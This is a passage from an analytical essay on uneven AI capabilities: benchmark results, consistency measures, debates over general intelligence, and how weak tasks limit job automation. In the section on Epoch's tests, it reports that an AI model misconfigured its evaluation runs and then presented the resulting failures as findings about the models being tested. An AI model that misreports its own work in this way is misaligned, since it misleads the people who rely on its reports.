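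Tests made from failures can also exaggerate later progress. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time will occasionally miss it, and one miss may be enough to put the question on the test. If the same model tries again, it will probably succeed, so its score will rise even though the model hasn't improved. This effect, called regression to the mean, could account for some of the gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but not for a rise from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

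New collections keep appearing. Kelly and colleagues cite *ObviousBench*, from July 2026, and *JaggedBench* (2026), which automates the search for weaknesses to measure whether a model's reasoning holds steady. Automation could help answer the sceptic. If researchers ran the same search on each generation of models and recorded how many questions it took to find a failure, a rising number would show directly that failures were becoming rarer. The search would have to stay the same because a better one would find more failures in an equally good model.

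Some of the newest gaps are of a different kind and involve tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises an update from METR, whose earlier work measured how long a task AI can complete. Abilities that a program can check were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

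Most people would find these tasks difficult, so failing at them doesn't count as failing at something easy. But the failures suggest that a profile can become smoother in one respect and more uneven in another. If coding keeps improving faster than judgment, the gap between them will grow even while models stop miscounting coffee mugs.

### Accuracy and consistency

All the measures so far use average scores, which hide unevenness between attempts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests for this unevenness in agents, which are models that take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. It compares 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

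The agents worked on 165 research and file-handling tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. The researchers had removed 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent tried each task five times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is its success rate on task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, its consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

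A task contributes 1 if the agent solves it on all five attempts or on none of them, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but consistency remained low for all the models and improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions each time, but in a different order.

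The researchers combined consistency with two other qualities, robustness and predictability, into an overall reliability score. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Its parts changed at different rates:

- Most models coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format, but many were still sensitive to a reworded request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
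- Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely.
- On GAIA, models did not get better at telling which of their own answers were right, and some of the newest got worse.

They scored safety separately so a good average couldn't hide rare, severe failures. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service job much less often, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

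The consistency formula makes slow progress somewhat likely. An agent that always fails a hard task scores 1 for consistency. If it learns to solve the task three times out of five, its score drops to 0.04, though few users would prefer the old version. An agent that improves on many hard tasks at once could therefore look less consistent for a while.

As accuracy approaches 100%, consistency must rise too. By this formula, a model that succeeds on 97.8% of attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra does on Humanity's First Exam, must have a consistency of at least 0.91. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found occurs mainly on longer tasks that agents still often fail. This slow progress matters most when nobody checks the work. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own if its failures are unpredictable.

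Newer models show the same difference between being able to do a task and doing it every time. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* test (November 2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 questions and GPT-6 Astra on 101. Models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, so the top scorers led on this test mainly because they repeated their correct answers much more consistently.

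## Do the failures show that a general ability is missing?

Failures at easy tasks do not by themselves show that AI models lack a general ability. People fail at easy tasks too, and a model that misreads one picture can usually read similar ones. Stronger evidence came from models failing at unfamiliar games that ordinary people could work out. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of those games when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning. It is still unclear how much relevant practice such models had in training, and whether they can use a newly learned rule as flexibly as people do.

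The argument that an ability is missing can be set out in four steps:

1. People have a general ability to learn new tasks from little experience.
2. A system with that ability would also manage the tasks that most people find simple.
3. The best AI models fail at some of those tasks.
4. Therefore, they lack the ability.

The third step is still true, though such failures are now rare on short questions. Few people dispute the first step, but there is disagreement about what the ability consists of.

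Fang and colleagues point out that when a task needs several abilities, a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. To count the coffee mugs in a picture, for example, a model has to see them, understand which ones to count and keep track of the number. A model that learned quickly but saw badly would miscount them, as a person without their glasses might. It is therefore better to test learning directly.

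### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet proposed such a test in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reports that he compares using a skill to driving on existing roads, and intelligence to building new ones.

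For tasks that a system has learned to a given standard, his measure is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system has practised. Prior knowledge is any relevant knowledge the system had before it started the task, and experience is its practice on the task. Suppose two systems learn equally unfamiliar games to the same standard, but one needs 10 units of knowledge and experience and the other needs 1,000. By this measure, the first is 100 times as intelligent.

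By this definition, an olympiad medal and a silly mistake about coffee mugs are both weak evidence about the intelligence of a system that has practised on huge numbers of maths problems, because neither shows how the system learns.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that prior knowledge would matter little. They rely only on basic ideas such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

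Chollet's assessment of AI has changed with the scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first set of puzzles using a very large amount of computing power. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models." In another post Willison quotes, Chollet said that passing this test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence.

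In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization." This is compatible with his praise for o3, because o3 reasoned before it answered. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around his puzzles, found that reasoning had limits too, and that frontier models' performance depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject.

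### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a harder test of the same idea, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026, which was direct evidence for the view that a general ability is missing. Chollet told Metz the following month that AI had many skills but no general intelligence.

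The evidence changed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and up to 99.9% with an adapted one. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests. The action count matters more for Chollet's definition than the score does, because it measures how quickly the model learned. Astra also wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan, which suggests that it was working the games out.

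But the comparison leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize counted actions within the games, not what Astra had learned before it saw them. If its training included thousands of similar puzzle games, it had far more relevant experience than the action count suggests. People also bring years of experience with objects and games, so nobody knows how the two totals compare. The count also excludes computing, and a full run of the test with Astra cost about $17,000 to $48,000, depending on the settings.

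A high score does not require a large budget, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. The system tried short series of moves, then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out. Developers did not train the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its notes and its current context.

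Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. If the earlier failures came from one missing ability, we might have expected a single new component to supply it. But human learning may also be a bundle of separate abilities, such as exploring, remembering and planning, that we call by one name.

ARC Prize has not concluded that the gap is closed. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, had already said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved benchmark would show that AI had not reached general intelligence, but that a perfect score would not mean that it had. On this interpretation, the test can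 support the missing-ability view but never refute it, although a high score still removes what had been the best evidence for it.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took a similar position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when Astra built them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

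### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a different case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and compared AI models to the first.

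*Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell in *The Yale Review* (June 2026), quotes his conclusion: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He called this "a very fundamental thing." In 2023 he had argued that a network trained to predict text learns about the world and about people's hopes and motivations, so he was not saying that models understand nothing.

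His remark predates the 2026 results, which don't clearly refute it because a model can learn in two ways. Training, the kind of learning that Sutskever's students illustrate, changes the model's internal numbers and requires a huge set of examples. A model can also learn within a single task from the information in it, such as the results of moves it has just tried, as success at ARC-AGI-3 demonstrates.

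A person who learns a game on Monday still knows it on Friday and may play other games better as a result. Astra's success shows that a model can learn a game quickly, but not that it keeps the skill after the session. In Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of ten abilities, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Notes can partly replace this memory, as Frieder's system shows, but reading an old note about one game is different from becoming a better player.

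Bhatia's sliding-tile model is a small example of what worried Sutskever. It had learned from a million solutions but couldn't make the last move of a puzzle on its own. Bhatia was most surprised that it failed at the easy puzzles, which people learn first.

### Mitchell's doubts about test scores

In the same essay, Mitchell argues more broadly that AI systems are inconsistent, fail to recognise when their answers are uncertain and struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. One of her examples is a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details.

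She also gives reasons why a high score may not reflect the ability it seems to measure. GPT-4 did very well on programming questions published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included the earlier ones. A network for judging skin lesions, described in a 2018 paper, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors often measure the lesions that worry them.

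Mitchell suspects that the cause is built into language models, which passively predict the next token, whereas people are curious, have bodies, act on the world and care about what happens. But her examples don't show that these differences cause the errors. Better training data or tests could reduce the problems with memorised questions, misleading photographs and irrelevant details, even if the model still had no body. She is also less pessimistic than her explanation might suggest, since she counts herself among the researchers trying to make models' abilities more even.

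The essay also describes some scholars' view that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or a library, through which people use what others have recorded. On this view, a model's uneven performance wouldn't raise the question of whether it has general intelligence, just as an excellent chemistry section and a poor gardening section don't raise that question about a library. The comparison fits a model that repeats what it has read better than one that works out the rules of a new game.

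### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Since Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. According to the paper, people who study language models almost always use the distinction to explain away the models' successes rather than their failures.

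*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of how a test can be failed for reasons other than a missing ability. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand how the question is worded. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons between people and models can also be unfair if the people get instructions and practice rounds but the model gets neither.

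OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were puzzled in July when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved old open problems in mathematics, did badly at the benchmark's games. Its score tripled after they changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

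ARC Prize found the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped Astra a great deal in the standard setup, where it had only its notes, but hardly at all when it could return to its earlier reasoning. In the standard setup, Astra probably spent much of the extra effort working out the same things again, so a low score there doesn't show that it can't learn the games.

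This defense is risky because people can use it to excuse any failure by saying the ability is there but hidden. It is convincing only if someone can identify the obstacle, remove it without supplying part of the answer, and see the model succeed. OpenAI's change meets most of these conditions, since everything the model kept was its own work. It is less clear whether losing track of one's reasoning is an outside obstacle, because people bring their own memory to a game, and remembering what they have tried is part of learning to play it.

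Bhatia's model did lack the general ability. It had learned a narrower skill than its test score suggested, and no such obstacle caused its failures.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Mitchell's research group has tested whether models that solve ARC-style puzzles find the rules the puzzle designers had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and asked for both the final grid and the rule behind it. The researchers then judged whether each rule matched the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way or was wrong.

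In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked for all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, puzzles given as numbers | 75.6% | About 27% |
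| People, puzzles given as pictures | 73% | About 7% |

So o3 matched people's scores but was much more likely to use shortcuts. The size of this gap is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. The input format may also explain part of the gap, because the models received tables of digits, in which the order of the colour numbers is an obvious pattern, while people saw only colours. Nobody has tested whether people given the digits would take the same shortcuts.

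When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they often worked out the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the right grid for 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the rule for 23.5% but the right grid for only 5.8%. Judging their abstract reasoning by their grids alone would therefore underestimate it with pictures, although it would overestimate it with digits.

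These models date from 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, continued the work with five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They reasoned that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in several ways. For each of 400 puzzles from the first ARC set, they asked the models to do five things besides solving it:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new examples follow it
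- invent a new example
- repair an example that breaks the rule
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them. The drop ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

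Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts from their separate test scores, because puzzles that were easy in one test tended to be easy in the others.

In another experiment, Beger and colleagues measured how much of the problem is ordinary inconsistency. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. When they gave the model each of the five tests once, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When they gave it the same test five times, it failed at least once in 20.2% of trials. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared even if the way the model had to use the rule had not changed.

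The researchers also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is not very surprising, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. The model also did each test in a fresh session, without seeing its program, so it had to work out the rule again each time, whereas a person would normally remember it.

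No group of ordinary people has taken all five tests. Two or three members of the team tried each handmade puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. People, too, may find it hard to write a program for a rule they can easily follow. The results show that a correct grid is weak evidence of a flexible grasp of the rule, but without a human comparison they don't show how far models fall short of people.

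### What repeated attempts show

Kelly and colleagues conclude from Humanity's First Exam that when frontier models fail elementary tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. In nearly every family of four similar prompts, each of the best models solves at least one.

If a model couldn't count at all, it would fail whole families of counting questions, and the correlation between failures within a family would be close to 1. For the 12 best models, the correlation is between 0.09 and 0.20. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families on average. The figure would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four prompts had been unrelated.

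This is good evidence that the models are not missing whole abilities such as counting or reading colours. It doesn't show that they could have answered the prompts they missed. Retrying those prompts is a more direct test. If a model can do a task but sometimes slips, a second or third attempt should usually succeed. The last column below gives the share of single-attempt failures that disappear when one success in four is enough:

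| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | About 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 42% |

Astra, the best model, makes few errors, and they cluster on prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. It can evidently do this kind of task, but not in those particular cases, so the conclusion of Kelly and colleagues is hard to accept as it stands for this model.

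Astra's results at a low reasoning setting support this. It was right on only 94.9% of single attempts, but its score with four attempts was the same 97.9%. Extra reasoning removed almost all of the occasional slips but did not reduce the persistent failures.

An ability with a limited range would produce this pattern. A person who reads well may still fail to read one doctor's handwriting, however often they try. Similarly, a model may count objects reliably until they overlap too much. Faulty prompts could also explain some of the persistent failures.

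The exam can't show whether a general ability is missing. It tests familiar kinds of task, such as counting and sorting, while Chollet and Sutskever are concerned with the ability to learn new ones. A model could score 100% without being able to learn anything, and a fast learner could do badly because of poor vision.

### One general factor in many scores

Research on human intelligence suggests another way to look for a general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. In this invented example, it works perfectly for three AI models:

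| | Maths | Law | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (*g* = 0) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Medium model (*g* = 1) | 60% | 65% | 20% |
| Large model (*g* = 2) | 80% | 80% | 30% |

If *g* is the model's general factor, its maths score is 40 + 20*g*, its law score is 50 + 15*g*, and its counting score is 10 + 10*g*. With real data, the fit is imperfect, so the equation for model *i* on test *j* needs an extra term:

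$$\text{score}_{ij} = a_j + b_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is the score on the test when *g* is zero, $b_j$ is how strongly the test reflects the general factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain.

Several studies have found something like this in real models. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described them better than one. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found strong evidence of a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, and larger models tended to score higher on it. In 2025, Epoch AI also found one large general dimension across benchmarks. The next largest dimension distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and maths, a combination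 typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

Humanity's First Exam tested 18 models from 2026 on symbolic, reasoning, spatial and visual tasks. The correlations between scores on these four types of task range from 0.77 to 0.98, and a single dimension accounts for about 90% of the variation. A model that is better than others at sorting letters is therefore very likely to be better at reading pictures too.

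That seems to contradict the idea that AI has only a collection of separate skills, but a serious objection is that all the scores can rise together even if no skill helps any other. The models differ in size, amount of training data and how recent they are, and a bigger training run includes more of everything. In the same way, a library with a large budget will have more books on both chemistry and gardening, although the chemistry books don't help gardeners.

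The pattern weakens among models of more similar quality. For the nine best models on the exam, the correlations range from 0.27 to 0.85, and one dimension accounts for about 68% of the variation. This is only a rough test of the objection, because nine models are very few and correlations also shrink in people when researchers compare only the top scorers.

To show that a general ability underlies a model's skills, researchers have to improve one skill and see whether others improve too. Yin and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that practice in mathematics also made a model much better at programming. Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, reported limited transfer between legal questions and classic tests of rationality. But they compared six older models without training any of them, so they can't show whether improving one skill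 in a model would improve the other.

A model's profile can be jagged even if there is a strong general factor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure whether any one model does equally well on different tasks. In the invented example, one number explains every score, yet the large model gets 80% in law and 30% in counting.

The analysis also can't reveal an ability that all the models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, and the test contributes nothing to the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a general factor calculated from their scores would leave memory out completely. Test statistics are therefore evidence against the claim that AI skills are unrelated, but they can't rule out that all the models lack something important.

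### People are uneven too

People are the standard of general intelligence in the missing-ability argument, but they also persistently fail at some simple tasks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look different because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. We don't conclude that people can't compare lengths, because they do it accurately in most other situations. Astra's repeated failures on a few pictures look similar, though the causes may be different.

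Human reasoning can also depend on wording. In one puzzle that Alsagheer and colleagues gave to models, you see four cards marked A, B, 4 and 7 and must decide which ones you need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same. If a model showed this pattern, critics might reasonably call the model brittle.

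Ordinary slips can also cause failures, and they account for nearly all the wrong human answers in Humanity's First Exam. The models' failures seem to have other causes. On the final questions, models were right 89% of the time when all four raters had answered correctly and 93% when one had slipped, so the questions people got wrong were no harder for the models.

Mitchell complains that AI errors are bizarre and hard to predict. Psychologists have had more than a century to catalogue human illusions, and most people share them, so people can allow for them in others. Different companies' models also share some errors and often fail the same prompt. But users have had only a few years to learn which mistakes to expect, and those mistakes change with each new model.

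People can also work around a weakness they know about, for example by using a ruler if they distrust their eyes or a calculator if they make mistakes in arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so their results don't show how many of the persistent failures would remain if a model could zoom in on a picture or mark each object as it counted. A fair test would also require the model to notice that it needed the tool, and most of the wrong answers on the exam contained no sign of doubt.

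## What does an uneven profile imply for forecasts of general AI?

An uneven profile makes AI's best results a poor guide to when it will be able to do whole jobs. Unlike a contest, a job combines many kinds of task, and the tasks AI does badly can limit the benefit of those it does well. This doesn't show that general AI is far off. People can do the weak parts themselves or reorganise the work to avoid them, and an AI that excels at AI research might help to remove its own weaknesses. Forecasters who agree that AI is uneven have given dates almost two decades apart.

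Forecasters also forecast different things. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years.

### How one slow task limits a job

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI makes nine tenths of it 100 times faster but doesn't change the other tenth. The 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 remain, so the job takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than before. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

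$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI can speed up only 90% of a job, even an infinitely fast AI could not make the whole job more than 10 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. But if AI could do 99% of the job 100 times faster, the whole job would become about 50 times faster. Progress on the weak tasks would therefore help much more in this case than further progress on the strong ones, which are mostly what contest medals measure.

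A ninefold speed-up would transform most occupations, but a person would still have to do 10 hours of the work, a tenth of the total. If AI can't do that tenth at all, nothing gets finished without the person. Cotra measures automation by how much output would fall if people stopped contributing, so a job can become nine times as productive without getting any closer to full automation. She notes that in every major sector, output would always have fallen by 100%. For AI research, her standard for full automation is that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

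The result depends on what happens to the slow part and on how much checking the fast part needs:

| Change to the example | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 9 times |
| A person spends 9 hours checking the AI's work | 19.9 | 5 times |
| AI does its part 1,000 times faster instead of 100 | 10.1 | 10 times |
| Half of the slow part becomes unnecessary | 5.9 | 17 times |

If workers can hand over the parts AI does well completely, one person can do the remaining 10 hours of work on each of ten jobs in the time that one job used to take. That requires enough demand for ten times the output, and jobs whose parts separate cleanly. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI already does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most commonly analysing data.

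People can also redesign a process so that it doesn't depend on what the AI does badly. A company whose AI misreads scanned forms can ask customers to type in their details. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. When someone solves it, many uses can become possible at once, so a forecaster who extrapolates from slow adoption may miss a jump. But better AI won't remove every bottleneck. Mollick's examples include clinical trials and regulatory approval.

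Finally, the formula assumes that the slow part stays the same size however good AI becomes at the rest. In AI research, the slow part includes waiting for experiments to run. Writing code faster doesn't shorten that wait, but a system that chose experiments far better than people do might need only half as many, as in the last row of the table.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

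Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65%. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to AI. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if an employee had submitted it. Hong, Burnham and Bye caution that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the task, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

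In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who knew the field could have corrected the limit quickly, but a reader who trusted the report would have been misled about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable's score of 174 on that index was a record when *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced it. The best general benchmark scores therefore did not reflect a 17-point difference in how well the two models did this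 organisation's work.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. But they also ranked their own output above better work by people, which makes it harder to use AI to check the work as well as do it.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This fits the weakest-task argument, under which we would expect automation to begin with single tasks rather than whole jobs. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average score down, so future rounds could make progress look slower than it is.

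The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animated videos. Human judges pass or fail each result based on whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The best AI system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026.

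Part of that gain came from the newer system's setup. A second agent examined each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and the top model, Claude Fable 5, had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. AI judges, when used in place of human ones, overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three.

### AI research at OpenAI

AI research matters most for forecasts because success there could speed up progress everywhere else. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It wrote that overall progress probably won't keep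 pace with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examines where the agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The 46% figure is consistent with the claim about longer tasks because the "intern" works under a person's direction.

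A simple calculation shows what such success rates are worth. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless, so the person has to do the task from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the person spends on average

$$0.5 + 3(1-p) \text{ hours.}$$

At a success rate of 79%, the expected time per task is 1.1 hours, so the person works about 2.7 times faster. At 46% it is 2.1 hours, or 1.4 times faster. At 25% it is 2.75 hours, which saves almost no time. The real figures will differ because failed attempts often contain something useful, but agents can do nearly half of a researcher's tasks and still save much less than half of the researcher's time.

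Agents also did poorly at finding new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These early results cover only one innovation, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a successful paper chosen in advance.

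### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the 2023 consultant experiment, has used the phrase "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that is general but uneven. In April 2025, he applied it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which he described as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

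By November 2026, he thought that the gaps had changed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in this sense, and writes that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations." (Humanity's First Exam, on which Fable 5.2 still made elementary mistakes with pictures, shows that this is too strong as a general claim.)

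In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works and annotated the poems with Auden's published views. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. However, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it.

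Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them itself. In the arithmetic above, the slow part is only a few minutes of feedback, so the speed-up was enormous for a user who could recognise good work. A user who couldn't would have been left with the first version. Mollick also wonders whether he caused some of these failures by not specifying what he wanted, which is hard to rule out when the missing quality is taste.

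Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable compared 22 ideas and designed a newsletter that would use public agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. As an entrepreneurship teacher, Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch because he doubted that Fable could run the business alone, but he suspected that it could with a few hours of human help a week.

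### When users can't see the gaps

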